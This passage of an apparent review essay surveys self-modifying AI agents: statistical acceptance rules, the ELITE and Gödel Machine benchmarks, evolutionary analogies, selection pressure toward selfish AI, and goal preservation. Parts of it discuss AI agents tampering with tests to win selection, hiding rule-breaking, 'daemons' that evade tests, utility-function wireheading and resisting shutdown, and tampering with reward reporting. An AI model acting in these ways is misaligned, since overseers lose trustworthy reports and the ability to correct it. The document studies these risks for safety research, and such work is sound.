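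One of their examples is an agent that sorts points on a line into two groups, using the sign of a polynomial. Each time it raises the polynomial's degree, it can fit its data at least as well as before. At degree 59, it can fit any labelling of 60 different points, even one chosen by tossing coins, so a perfect score on those points would not be evidence that the agent had learned anything.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. For a self-modifying agent, the relevant family contains every classifier available to any version of the agent that its own rules could produce. Wang and colleagues prove that this family is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that, for any desired accuracy, there is a number of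 examples that will probably be enough to get that close to the best classifier in the family, whatever the source of the data.

Limiting the capacity of each version of an agent separately is not enough to limit the capacity of the agent as a whole. For example, a version that can give only one fixed list of answers has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can switch between all possible lists can fit any data.

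Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule with two requirements. First, the new version's error rate R̂ on separate validation data must be lower than the old version's by a set margin:

R̂(new) ≤ R̂(old) − (2ε + τ).

Second, the new version must belong to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. ε limits how far any family member's measured performance on the validation data is likely to be from its true performance. It counts twice because the measured performance may be too low for the old version and too high for the new one. τ is the smallest real improvement the agent will accept.

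With high probability, every change that passes reduces the true error by at least τ. This limits how many changes the agent can accept. If its error starts at 50%, the lowest error in the family is 10% and τ is two percentage points, it can accept at most 20 changes.

For the 20 variants and the original agent, a standard bound at 95% confidence gives an ε of about 24 points on 60 tasks, so a variant would have to beat the original by 47 points plus τ. With 6,000 tasks, the required margin falls to 4.7 points plus τ.

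If an agent may write any harness of up to 20,000 characters, at eight bits each, the family of possible harnesses is much bigger, at about 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰. By the same bound, the agent would need about 22 million tasks to bring ε down to five points. It needs far fewer if it uses fresh tasks for each comparison. About 880 are enough to compare one old version with one new version, provided both are fixed before the test.

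The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Training and validation examples are independent and come from a single, unchanging source.
- The cost of any one error is bounded, and each version uses the classifier that best fits its training data.
- The family, the cap and the margin do not depend on the validation results.
- If the agent changes several parts of itself, the cap covers all the combinations it could reach.
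- The agent cannot weaken the acceptance rule.

Real agents often violate the first assumption, since the bugs a coding agent meets next year will differ from this year's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn well despite being too flexible for worst-case guarantees of this kind, so an agent that exceeds the cap loses the guarantee but may still learn. How to calculate a useful cap for a whole agent, with its tools, memory and model, remains an open problem.

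### Choosing changes without benchmark scores

An agent could also avoid choosing changes that scored well by luck if it didn't use scores at all. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* with a system called ELITE. In each round, the agent reads its own code, proposes seven improvements and builds each one on a separate copy of itself. Simple programs check that each copy compiles, loads its tools and changes only permitted files. The agent then reads the copies that pass, judges which changes work together, overlap, conflict or are incomplete, and writes one new version that combines the best of them. If this version passes further checks on its tool calls and main loop, it replaces the old one.

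In one round, one copy of the agent could report whether a command had failed, but stopped working when the output was very long. Another copy could read long output but did not report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output along with the correct failure code.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, which used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. All three systems started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All scores below except the starting agent's are averages over three runs.

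| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

ELITE did almost as well as the Darwin and Huxley machines on the 60 tasks without access to any scores, and better on the other two benchmarks. It cost about $8 per run, compared with $45 for the Darwin machine and $30 for the Huxley machine. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE again scored somewhat lower than both machines on Pro and higher on the other two benchmarks.

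The Darwin and Huxley machines' gains on Pro barely carried over to the other benchmarks. Selection that favoured luck or edits suited to those 60 tasks would produce this pattern, but it is probably not the whole explanation, because ELITE also gained much more on Pro than elsewhere even though it had no access to Pro scores. In the first round that produced a new version, six of the seven separate copies already scored between 77% and 83%. The starting agent probably had a weakness that mattered most on Pro and was easy to fix.

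In a single run of another version, Ren and colleagues tested the seven copies on 30 Pro tasks in each round and kept the best one instead of combining them. The final agent scored 91.7% on Pro, 70.0% on Verified and 62.0% on Polyglot. Choosing by score helped on Pro, the benchmark used for selection. The lower results on Verified and Polyglot could be chance, since those tests had only 50 tasks each.

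Without the basic checks, the average over the three benchmarks was 52.0%, well below the starting agent's 62.7%. But these checks establish only that a new version runs, much like the check that failed to prevent GPT-5.6 Luna's harness from getting worse. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, ELITE accepted five new versions, two of which scored lower than the versions they replaced, and the agent had no way to detect this. Reading code can be a good way to choose what to try, but benchmark scores were needed to show that ELITE had improved.

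### Whether reasonable changes can add up to a reckless policy

ELITE recovered from its two bad updates, and its final version scored 86.7% on Pro in that run. Commenters on *Another take on agent foundations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether a more powerful agent could rely on recovering in this way. They discussed the alternative of "zero-shot reasoning", which means getting something new and complex right the first time, with good reason to be confident in it.

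One commenter thought that an agent usually wouldn't need formal proof, because a bad change would probably make the agent only somewhat worse at its work, leaving it competent enough to notice and undo the change. For example, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2 performed well despite a bug that penalised its players for reaching level 25. An agent could also try each change on a copy of itself first.

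Another commenter asked what would happen if a change affected the way the agent judges changes. Lenat's program EURISKO sometimes damaged itself so badly that its programmer had to notice and restart it. The commenter also worried that an agent might act recklessly even if each change seemed worthwhile, because a policy of accepting changes at that level of certainty would probably lead to disaster.

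The arithmetic supports this worry if the damage is permanent. Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of causing damage that will be permanent unless the agent catches and reverses it. That may be an acceptable risk for one valuable change, but if the agent reverses none of the damage, the chance of at least one permanent error after 1,000 independent changes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the agent catches and reverses nine out of ten errors, the chance falls to about 10%. The first commenter's position therefore depends on the agent being able to detect errors and keeping that ability as it changes itself.

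The first commenter replied that a capable agent would understand this danger and be especially careful with such changes. The second doubted this, since reasoning correctly about self-modification may require a complicated theory that the agent does not know it needs. They also discussed "daemons", parts of a system that perform well to gain influence and later work against the system. A daemon could go undetected by passing tests on a copy of the agent. The first commenter took this risk seriously but doubted that formal reasoning would remove it, and recommended studying daemons directly.

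The second commenter's point about policies is sound, but it does not mean that every change needs a proof. An agent can limit its total risk and divide that risk among the changes it expects to make. Wang and colleagues' rule is similar, because its probability of failure covers all accepted changes together, however many there are. However, the rule controls the average error, which a rare disaster may hardly affect.

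To keep the total risk over 1,000 changes below 1%, the risk from each change would have to be at most about one in 100,000. Testing can hardly establish this, because to be 95% confident that failures are that rare, the agent would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, under the same conditions it will meet in use. Where a small part of the code could cause irreversible damage, proving that it won't may be easier than testing it.

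## How far the comparison with evolution holds

The Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines are named after biologists, and they improve by varying agents and building on the successful ones. But the comparison with evolution conflates three biological processes. When a population evolves, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the mix of variants shifts over the generations, though no individual has to change. When an organism repairs itself, one individual changes within its own lifetime. A lineage can also evolve greater evolvability, which means its members produce useful variants more readily than their ancestors did.

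| Process | Biological case | Closest artificial cases |
|---|---|---|
| A population evolves | Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic | The Darwin Gödel Machine |
| An organism repairs itself | A flatworm regrows its head | The six-legged robot, MOSS |
| A lineage evolves the ability to change | Bacteria acquire a stretch of DNA that mutates easily | Hyperagents, the Huxley-Gödel Machine |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive resembles a population because a weak agent can stay in it without doing harm. The six-legged robot and MOSS are more like injured animals, since the robot has only one body to keep going and MOSS has only one live program. Ashby's homeostat shared features with both, since it was a single individual but its changes were as blind as mutations.

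*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a case of evolvability from 2025. Barnett and colleagues forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to alternate between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a short, repetitive stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a switch between them. The Huxley machine applies similar pressure because it rates an agent by its descendants' results. The Darwin machine rates an agent by its own score, so any improvement in its ability to produce good descendants is a side effect.

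### Mutation under stress

The nearest biological parallel to an agent that changes itself when its work goes badly is a bacterium that mutates faster under stress. *Stress-induced mutation via DNA breaks in Escherichia coli* (Rosenberg, Shee and colleagues, 2012) describes how this happens in a common gut bacterium when three events occur at once.

The process starts when both strands of a DNA molecule break. The cell repairs the break by copying the damaged stretch from an identical piece of DNA, normally with very few errors. The break can also set off the SOS response, an emergency programme that increases the activity of about 40 genes. One of them produces DNA polymerase IV, an error-prone copying enzyme, whose level rises tenfold. Even then, the accurate enzyme keeps doing the repairs. The error-prone enzymes take part only if a second stress, such as starvation, has switched on the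 cell's general stress response. Nobody yet knows exactly how that response enables them to take part.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by engineering bacteria to cut their own DNA at a chosen site. In starving cells, the cuts increased mutations in genes on the same DNA molecule 50 to 6,000-fold. Well-fed cells with a cut also mutated if the researchers artificially switched on the general stress response. In cells with a cut, the stress response therefore triggers mutations whether or not the cell is actually starving.

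Because the mutations require two alarms, they occur only at certain times, and they are also concentrated near the break. *What is mutation?* (Fitzgerald and Rosenberg, 2019) reports that they are most common within a thousand DNA letters of the break and drop almost to the normal rate about 60,000 letters away. The genome has 4.6 million letters, so most of it mutates at close to the normal rate.

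A third limit concerns which cells mutate. In *Mutability and Importance of a Hypermutable Cell Subpopulation that Produces Stress-Induced Mutants*, Gonzalez, Hadany and colleagues (2008) studied starving bacteria that had regained the ability to digest lactose. These mutants carry about 20 times as many mutations in unrelated genes as their starving neighbours, but their later mutation rate is normal. A small group of cells seems to mutate heavily for a short time while the rest of the colony stays unchanged and ready to grow if food returns. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated that each mutant had between 1 and 3.4 extra clusters of mutations, few enough for it to remain healthy. Biologists agree that this group exists, but some think it produces nearly all the lactose-digesting mutants, while others think it produces only about a tenth.

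### An evolved function or a side effect

Because of these limits, the mechanism looks like a way to speed up adaptation when a cell most needs it. The rival view is that cells under stress use error-prone enzymes because these enzymes help them survive, and that the mutations are an unwanted side effect.

The two views are hard to separate for the SOS response alone, since a cell with damaged DNA needs the response to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues think that break repair offers a cleaner test. Cells without polymerase IV or the general stress response repair their breaks just as well, or better, and with fewer mutations, so break repair doesn't require the errors. An evolved function is therefore possible but not established, because the polymerase and the stress response also help cells survive other kinds of trouble, and selection could have kept them for that reason.

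More than 80% of 787 natural strains of *E. coli* mutate faster under stress, and the tendency varies with their habitat. *Stress-Induced Mutagenesis, Gambler Cells, and Stealth Targeting Antibiotic-Induced Evolution* takes this variation as a sign of selection. It may well be, but habitats also differ in how much a stress response helps a cell survive, so the pattern doesn't show whether selection acted on that benefit or on a benefit from the mutations themselves.

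Torres-Barceló, Kojadinovic and colleagues (2015), in *The SOS response increases bacterial fitness, but not evolvability*, measured the response's effects on fitness and mutation rate separately. They compared normal *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with a strain that could not switch on the SOS response, under a dose of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin that roughly halved the number of living cells. In overnight competition, the SOS response raised fitness, measured by relative growth, by 6.78%. It also raised the mutation rate by 38%, from 1.17 to 1.62 mutations per ten million cell generations.

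The researchers then let 24 populations of each strain evolve in the antibiotic for about 200 generations and measured the fitness of ten populations per strain. Average fitness rose by 35% and the dose needed to stop growth rose eightfold, with no difference between the strains by the end. The strain without the SOS response had started about 8% less fit and caught up, so it adapted faster at first.

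Torres-Barceló and colleagues offer two explanations. First, as the bacteria became resistant, they suffered less damage, and SOS activity fell by about half, which would have reduced the supply of extra mutations. Second, the SOS response helps susceptible cells compete, which makes resistance less of an advantage. If, for illustration, susceptible cells without the response grew at 80% of the rate of resistant ones, a 6.78% gain would take them to about 85%, reducing the advantage of resistance from 20 percentage points to about 15. A new mutation's chance of surviving its first few generations is roughly proportional to its benefit, so that chance would fall by about a quarter, cancelling nearly all of the 38% increase in mutations.

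Software can have the same problem. If an agent's harness retries every failed command, the agent can still work despite an underlying fault. Repairing the fault will then hardly raise the agent's score, so a rule that selects by score may not select the repair.

*Resistance potentiators* (2026), a review, concludes that stress-induced mutation speeds up the evolution of antibiotic resistance. The dose may explain why this disagrees with the result of Torres-Barceló and colleagues. If a dose kills every susceptible cell, the SOS response can't reduce the advantage of resistance, and extra mutations should help. Torres-Barceló and colleagues make this prediction and cite an earlier experiment in infected mice that supports it. Their result therefore rules out a general benefit to adaptation, but not a benefit under lethal stress.

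Dellus-Gur, Ram and Hadany (2017), in *Errors in mutagenesis and the benefit of cell-to-cell signalling*, modelled bacteria that misjudge their own condition. Even with a 30% error rate, these bacteria adapted to a new environment faster than bacteria with a constant low mutation rate. Once adapted, however, they had lower average fitness, because false alarms kept healthy cells mutating. Nearly all of this loss disappeared when cells raised their mutation rate fully only if chemical signals from their neighbours also indicated stress. At the time, no experiment had shown that bacteria control their mutation rate this way. A company running many copies of one agent could use a similar check, letting a copy change itself only when other copies fail at the same kind of task. This check would not catch a faulty test, because every copy would fail it.

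### Cairns and directed mutation

In 1988, the biologist John Cairns and colleagues made a much stronger claim, that bacteria "can choose which mutations they should produce". They had put bacteria with a broken gene for digesting lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. The bacteria could not grow, but colonies that had regained the ability to digest lactose kept appearing, and their timing seemed to rule out mutants that had existed beforehand. *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate* (2026) quotes the claim as an example of overreach.

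Later experiments did not support the idea that the cells chose their mutations. The mutants had many changes in unrelated genes, which is hard to explain if the cells were directing mutations to the lactose gene. Rosenberg and colleagues describe another test in which the longer bacteria starved, the more of them became resistant to tetracycline, even though no antibiotic was present to make resistance useful.

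Two explanations remained. Starvation may raise the mutation rate, or starving cells may make extra copies of the weakly working lactose gene, which gives ordinary mutation more targets. Cairns was right that something unusual happens in starving cells, but *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* points out that mutations are random with respect to their benefit under both explanations.

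Some bacteria make directed changes to their genomes. Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, set three conditions for a directed change: the environment causes it, it affects a specific part of the genome, and it helps against whatever caused it. Random mutation under stress reliably meets only the first condition. The bacterial immune system CRISPR meets all three. It inserts a fragment of an invading virus's DNA into a particular place in the cell's genome, and the cell and its descendants can then use the fragment to recognise and destroy that virus.

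The SymPy note about bin/test also meets all three conditions, since a failed command led to a lasting instruction that prevented the same failure. An agent that reads its own error messages is therefore closer to CRISPR than to a mutating bacterium. But a language model has to diagnose the fault, while CRISPR copies its record directly from the virus without diagnosing anything. GPT-5.6 Luna's harness got worse because the model's diagnosis was wrong. An outdated note also stays in an agent's memory until someone removes it, whereas CRISPR records decay quickly once a cell stops encountering the virus.

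### Flatworms that regrow tolerant heads

An animal can also adapt to a new stress within its own lifetime. The flatworm *Dugesia japonica* loses its head in water containing barium chloride, which blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells. Many worms then grow a new head that tolerates the chemical. Earlier work had pooled worms before measuring gene activity, so it could not show whether different worms adapted in different ways.

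Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, measured worms individually. They put 50 worms in separate dishes of barium chloride and 35 in plain water. After 23 days, they analysed 12 worms that had regrown their heads in barium, six intact worms from plain water, and six that had grown from tail pieces in plain water.

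Of about 39,700 genes, only 132 differed in activity between the barium worms and the intact ones. The tail-grown worms differed from the intact ones in 1,853 genes, and only 42 genes differed in both comparisons, so tolerance to barium is mostly separate from ordinary regrowth. Several of the more active genes control the movement of charged particles across cell membranes, which could help restore the electrical balance that barium upsets.

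Ten of the 12 barium worms had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two may represent a second solution, though Kapsetaki and colleagues caution that two worms are too few to be sure. In a separate comparison, worms kept alone and worms kept in groups of 30 consistently differed in only two gene products, so a worm does not seem to need neighbours to find the solution.

These results make it very unlikely that the worms tried whole patterns of gene activity at random. Even if each gene could only be on or off, 39,700 genes would allow more than 10¹¹⁹⁰⁰ patterns. Such a search could succeed within weeks only if a large share of the patterns worked, and then ten of 12 worms would be unlikely to have ended up so alike. The worms must have had some way to narrow the search. They may be able to keep partial successes, as in Ashby's faster method. They may also have inherited a set of responses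 to electrical trouble, which would play the same role as the six-legged robot's map of gaits. In that case, much of the search took place over millions of years of evolution, just as most of the robot's search took place before any leg broke.

The researchers can't distinguish these possibilities, because measuring a worm's gene activity destroys the worm, so they can't follow one animal from losing its head to growing a new one. They also analysed only worms that had fully recovered, and some had died, so any failed attempts at a solution are missing from the data. Some of the 132 changes may have nothing to do with tolerance. Immune genes, for example, may have become more active because bacteria were feeding on the remains of the old head. And because each measurement combined all of a worm's cells, the researchers can't rule out that a few tolerant cells survived and built the new head,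 which would make the repair partly selection among cells.

The worms show that a repair can restore the same result by different means. A regrown worm looks the same as an untreated one, but its gene activity is different. If its reference state had been its former gene activity, a perfect repair would have produced another head that barium would destroy.

### Why random change suits populations

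Most random changes to a working system are useless or harmful. *Bacterial Persister Cells as Evolutionary Catalysts of Antibiotic Resistance* (2026) says this of mutations under antibiotic stress, and adds that selection enriches the few that help. Suppose 1,000 bacteria each undergo one random change, and 900 of the changes are harmful, 90 are neutral and ten are helpful. In each generation, the number of cells with a harmful change halves, the number with a neutral change stays the same, and the number with a helpful change grows by half. After ten generations, about one cell has a harmful change, 90 have a neutral one and 577 have a helpful one. Cells with a helpful change have gone from 1% of the population to 86%.

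A single deployed agent with the same odds has a 90% chance of making itself worse with its first change. It has no unaltered relatives to take over its work, so its users get the worse version. If it makes ten changes and keeps them all, the chance that none is harmful is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Even a helpful change may outlast the problem it addressed. *Adaptation delay causes a burst of mutations in bacteria* notes that permanent genetic changes rarely benefit an individual once the stress is over.

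Keeping an archive of earlier versions gives a single agent back part of the advantage that a population has. If the agent alters and tests copies of itself while leaving the working version alone, a bad change wastes only the test. If each change has a 1% chance of helping, testing 300 copies gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that helps. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 per agent, this would cost $105,000. Changes written by a language model are more likely to help than random ones, so the search would usually need fewer copies.

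The test also has to be accurate. Suppose ten of 1,000 variants are helpful, and the test passes all ten but also wrongly passes one in 20 of the others. It then accepts about 50 neutral or harmful variants, so only one accepted change in six is an improvement. Bacteria face the equivalent of a new test in every generation, which removes such mistakes. Retesting the 60 accepted variants in an archive on fresh tasks can do the same, and would leave the ten helpful ones and two or three others.

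Companies can also limit changes to a few copies of an agent, as the bacteria limit mutation to a few cells. With 1,000 copies in use, a company could update ten of them and compare their work with that of the rest. This limits the damage a bad change can do, but going back to an earlier version will not restore files that the altered one deleted.

### Whether selection will favour selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will produce AI systems that act against human interests, even if nobody wants them to. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, since companies build many kinds, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever succeeds.

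Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, one company may tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has the same options and a few more, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will copy it. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because customers will go to less careful developers whose agents do better.

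Unlike in natural evolution, people choose which AI systems survive, but Hendrycks argues that competition largely determines their choices, because a company that picks the safest agent over the most effective one loses ground. Training can't remove every form of deception from a flexible agent that understands its situation, and withdrawing an agent may be too costly once a business depends on it.

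Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is less Darwinian when intelligent designers plan the variations and, more importantly, choose among them. Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness is based on blind selection in the wild, but Lewontin's conditions also cover guided selection.

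They add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on safety because passengers and regulators punish crashes. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But they caution that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for aggression as people have bred fighting dogs.

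Much of this dispute depends on whether the people doing the selecting can see the trait they want to avoid. A dog bite or a plane crash is hard to miss, but an agent that breaks a rule without getting caught looks like a good agent. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. This is a good answer to the idea that an agent schemes to survive selection, but a weaker one when agents are selected by score, because that doesn't require the agent to have a motive. If an agent in an archive scores higher because it has tampered with a test, an automatic rule will give it more offspring, and dozens of rounds may pass before a person looks at the code.

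Self-modification complicates the comparison with breeding. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system that plans its own changes would not evolve blindly either, because its foresight would guide the process. That is plausible, but the agent would then be both the breeder and the animal, and people would lose the control over reproduction that defines domestication. The result would depend on the agent's goals. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. Present systems are still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which models to train and release.

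### Selection and the goals it produces

Another safety argument uses human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex, status and affection, rather than people whose main aim is to have as many descendants as possible. Acting on those wants usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time, but became less likely to do so when conditions changed. People with contraception can have sex without having children, and, as Boudry and Friederich note, birth rates have fallen sharply in country after country. Similarly, developers who select AI systems by their scores could end up with a system that wants something that only accompanied high scores during training, and that pursues it even when it no longer accompanies them.

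Hendrycks expects AI systems to behave as if they wanted to spread, because those that spread are the ones that remain. Human evolution suggests instead that a product of selection may care about something else entirely, as couples who choose not to have children do. Both can be right over different periods, because a mind can depart from what selection favours faster than selection can correct it, but selection acts on behaviour for as long as it continues. Hendrycks also considers accounts in which a training flaw leads an AI to value the means to a goal as the goal itself, and finds them fragile compared with the argument from selection among many competing systems.

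Critics of the precedent argue that evolution is the wrong comparison for training. Evolution could shape a brain only through genes, which set up a learning process and leave the details to experience. Training adjusts a network's weights directly, in response to its behaviour on each example. These critics see training as more like a person's learning, and people often do come to value what their upbringing rewarded. The objection is strong for systems that retrain their weights, but weaker for an archive of agents with frozen weights, where a score determines which agents have offspring and nothing corrects an agent's behaviour step by step.

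Early humans also could not have aimed at genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model can represent what its developers want, so training could in principle make that its goal. But a model could understand this goal without having it, just as people who understand evolution do not start trying to maximise the number of their descendants.

Developers can also look for a mismatch and correct it, which evolution could not do. They can test an agent in unfamiliar conditions, examine its internal activity and change the training when the results are bad. Dog breeders had far cruder methods and still got friendly dogs by selecting for friendliness itself. Developers' methods give them an advantage as long as their tests cover the conditions in which the agent's goal would diverge from the score. Tests can miss those conditions, just as no test under ancestral conditions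 would have revealed how people would use contraception.

Finally, humans are only one case, and not an obvious failure in evolutionary terms, since there are more than eight billion of us. Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. But one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, and evolution and training differ too much to infer a probability for AI.

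## Whether an agent keeps its goal when it changes itself

An agent that can modify itself could replace its own goal. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would not. A goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the agent still work towards it, so the agent has a reason to protect its goal even if nobody designed it to.

### The argument for goal preservation

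The argument has three premises: the agent judges possible futures by its current goal, it can foresee how changing itself would affect its later behaviour, and a later version with a different goal would serve the current goal worse. Suppose an agent's goal is to deliver parcels on time, and it could rewrite itself to save fuel instead. After the rewrite, it would count a late delivery that saved fuel as a success. But it has to decide before the rewrite, when its goal still counts late deliveries as failures, so it rejects the change.

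The agent protects its goal because doing so helps get parcels delivered, which is also why it keeps the van in good repair. This conclusion does not require the agent to have a survival instinct or any attachment to the goal.

Any of the premises can be false. An agent might judge a change by how satisfied it would be afterwards, or fail to foresee that tidying its memory will delete the rule defining a late parcel. Adopting a different goal can also serve the present one better. If the company is about to scrap every agent that ignores fuel costs, a version that saves fuel and delivers 80% of parcels on time is better for punctuality than no agent.

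### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter put the argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In one of their models an agent can change its policy (its rule for choosing actions), and in the other it can change its utility function. The two models are nearly interchangeable because any policy is the best one for some goal, even if that goal is just to follow the policy.

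How an agent uses this freedom depends on how it calculates the value of a future. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent. In the table, u_t is the agent's utility function at the current time t, and u_{k+1} is the one it will have just after step k. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise, on average | How it expects to choose later actions |
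|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Σ γ^{k−t} u_{k+1}, the score under its future goals | By its present policy (the result is the same if it foresees the change) |
| Ignorant | Σ γ^{k−t} u_t, the score under its present goal | By its present policy, whatever it changes |
| Realistic | Σ γ^{k−t} u_t, the score under its present goal | By the policy it will really have |

One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that resets its utility function so that every situation scores 1. To see what each kind of agent would do, suppose that each time step is one game, a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and γ is 0.9. The agent wins 60% of its games while it is trying to win, and 10% once it stops trying. An average score of s per game then gives a discounted total of s/(1 − 0.9) = 10s.

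| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of swapping it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | Keeps |

The swap gives the hedonistic agent a total of ten, the highest possible, so no other change could look better to it. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, though it might also not care whether it is shut down. The ignorant agent has no reason to make or avoid the swap, so it could ruin its own play by accident.

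For realistic agents, they prove that self-modification does no harm by the standard of the original goal. Let Q₁(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h, according to the original utility function. If the agent's initial policy π₁ is optimal, then at every later time t,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

An optimal agent that changes its policy still acts as well as it would have under the original one. Adopting a policy that acts worse in some situation that might arise would lower the expected value of the agent's present choice, so the agent would not adopt it. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

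The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent chooses perfectly, and knows which actions would change it and how.
- Its utility function doesn't reward or punish self-modification as such, and its internal changes do not directly affect the environment.
- The guarantee covers only the situations that the agent's own choices can lead to.
- The guarantee covers the utility function but not the information that feeds it. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won.

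An agent that protects its goal perfectly will keep that goal even if it is bad. If its designers meant the utility function to improve as the agent learned what they wanted, the agent would have a reason to turn off that learning. It might also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

Everitt and colleagues' result makes Omohundro's conclusion more precise and narrower. Intelligence alone does not make an agent keep its goal, since a very capable hedonistic agent would find the command that resets its utility function sooner than a less capable one.

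### How small errors can grow

No real agent chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but allowed the agent to make small errors. They call an agent an ε-optimiser if its choice falls short of the best possible total value by at most ε. If this is true of a self-modifying agent at the start, its expected shortfall from step t onwards can be as large as

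min(ε/γ^{t−1}, 1/(1 − γ)),

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most utility that any agent could obtain.

The shortfall can grow because the agent discounts the future. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^{t−1}δ at the start, so a change that is ruinous much later can seem almost harmless now. With γ = 0.9, the maximum utility is 10. If ε is 0.01, the possible loss grows to about 0.1 after 22 steps, to 1 after 44, and to the full 10 after 66. Making the agent ten times more accurate would delay the full loss by only about 22 steps. Discounting less helps more, because at γ = 0.99 the possible loss takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold.

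Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that always choose what seems best to them but are too impatient or have a slightly wrong utility function or model of the world. These agents lose some value, but self-modification doesn't increase the loss. If the utility function is off by at most 0.01 in every situation, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 out of 10, however long it runs. The agent never adopts a new version of itself that is worse by its own standard, so the original error does not grow.

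This is less reassuring for trained systems than it may sound, because a goal learned in training could be nearly right in familiar situations and badly wrong elsewhere. However, the exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would lose that much. Their model also leaves out people who could correct the agent.

A simpler calculation, not part of their model, illustrates how small losses compound. If every change loses 1% of what remains of an agent's original goal, about 37% is left after 100 changes (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent that compares each version only with the one before it will never see a difference of more than 1%. If it compares each version with the original and allows a total loss of up to 5%, it will reject the sixth change. Nobody can yet measure a goal in percentages, and real errors may partly cancel out, but the calculation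 is still a reason to keep the original goal on record as a fixed reference.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

An agent that took these risks seriously might decide not to change at all. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable successor would threaten an AI for the same reasons it would threaten people. The successor's goals might differ from theirs, and it would be better at achieving them. An AI that understood this would not improve itself until it knew how to align the improved version with itself. The Löbian obstacle is one reason it might wait a long time for proof, but Salib's argument relies on how training works.

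Salib's example is an AI trained to make paper clips. If its goal counts only the clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that goal will count only its own clips, and the two will compete for metal. The AI could avoid this by using a shared score for both, but the successor might still learn to value something that accompanied a high score. For example, the first AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor would then be a failure by the first AI's values, even though it did better on the training score.

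The same thing could happen if the AI retrained its own weights. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI also cannot simply copy its learned values into a successor, because those values are spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

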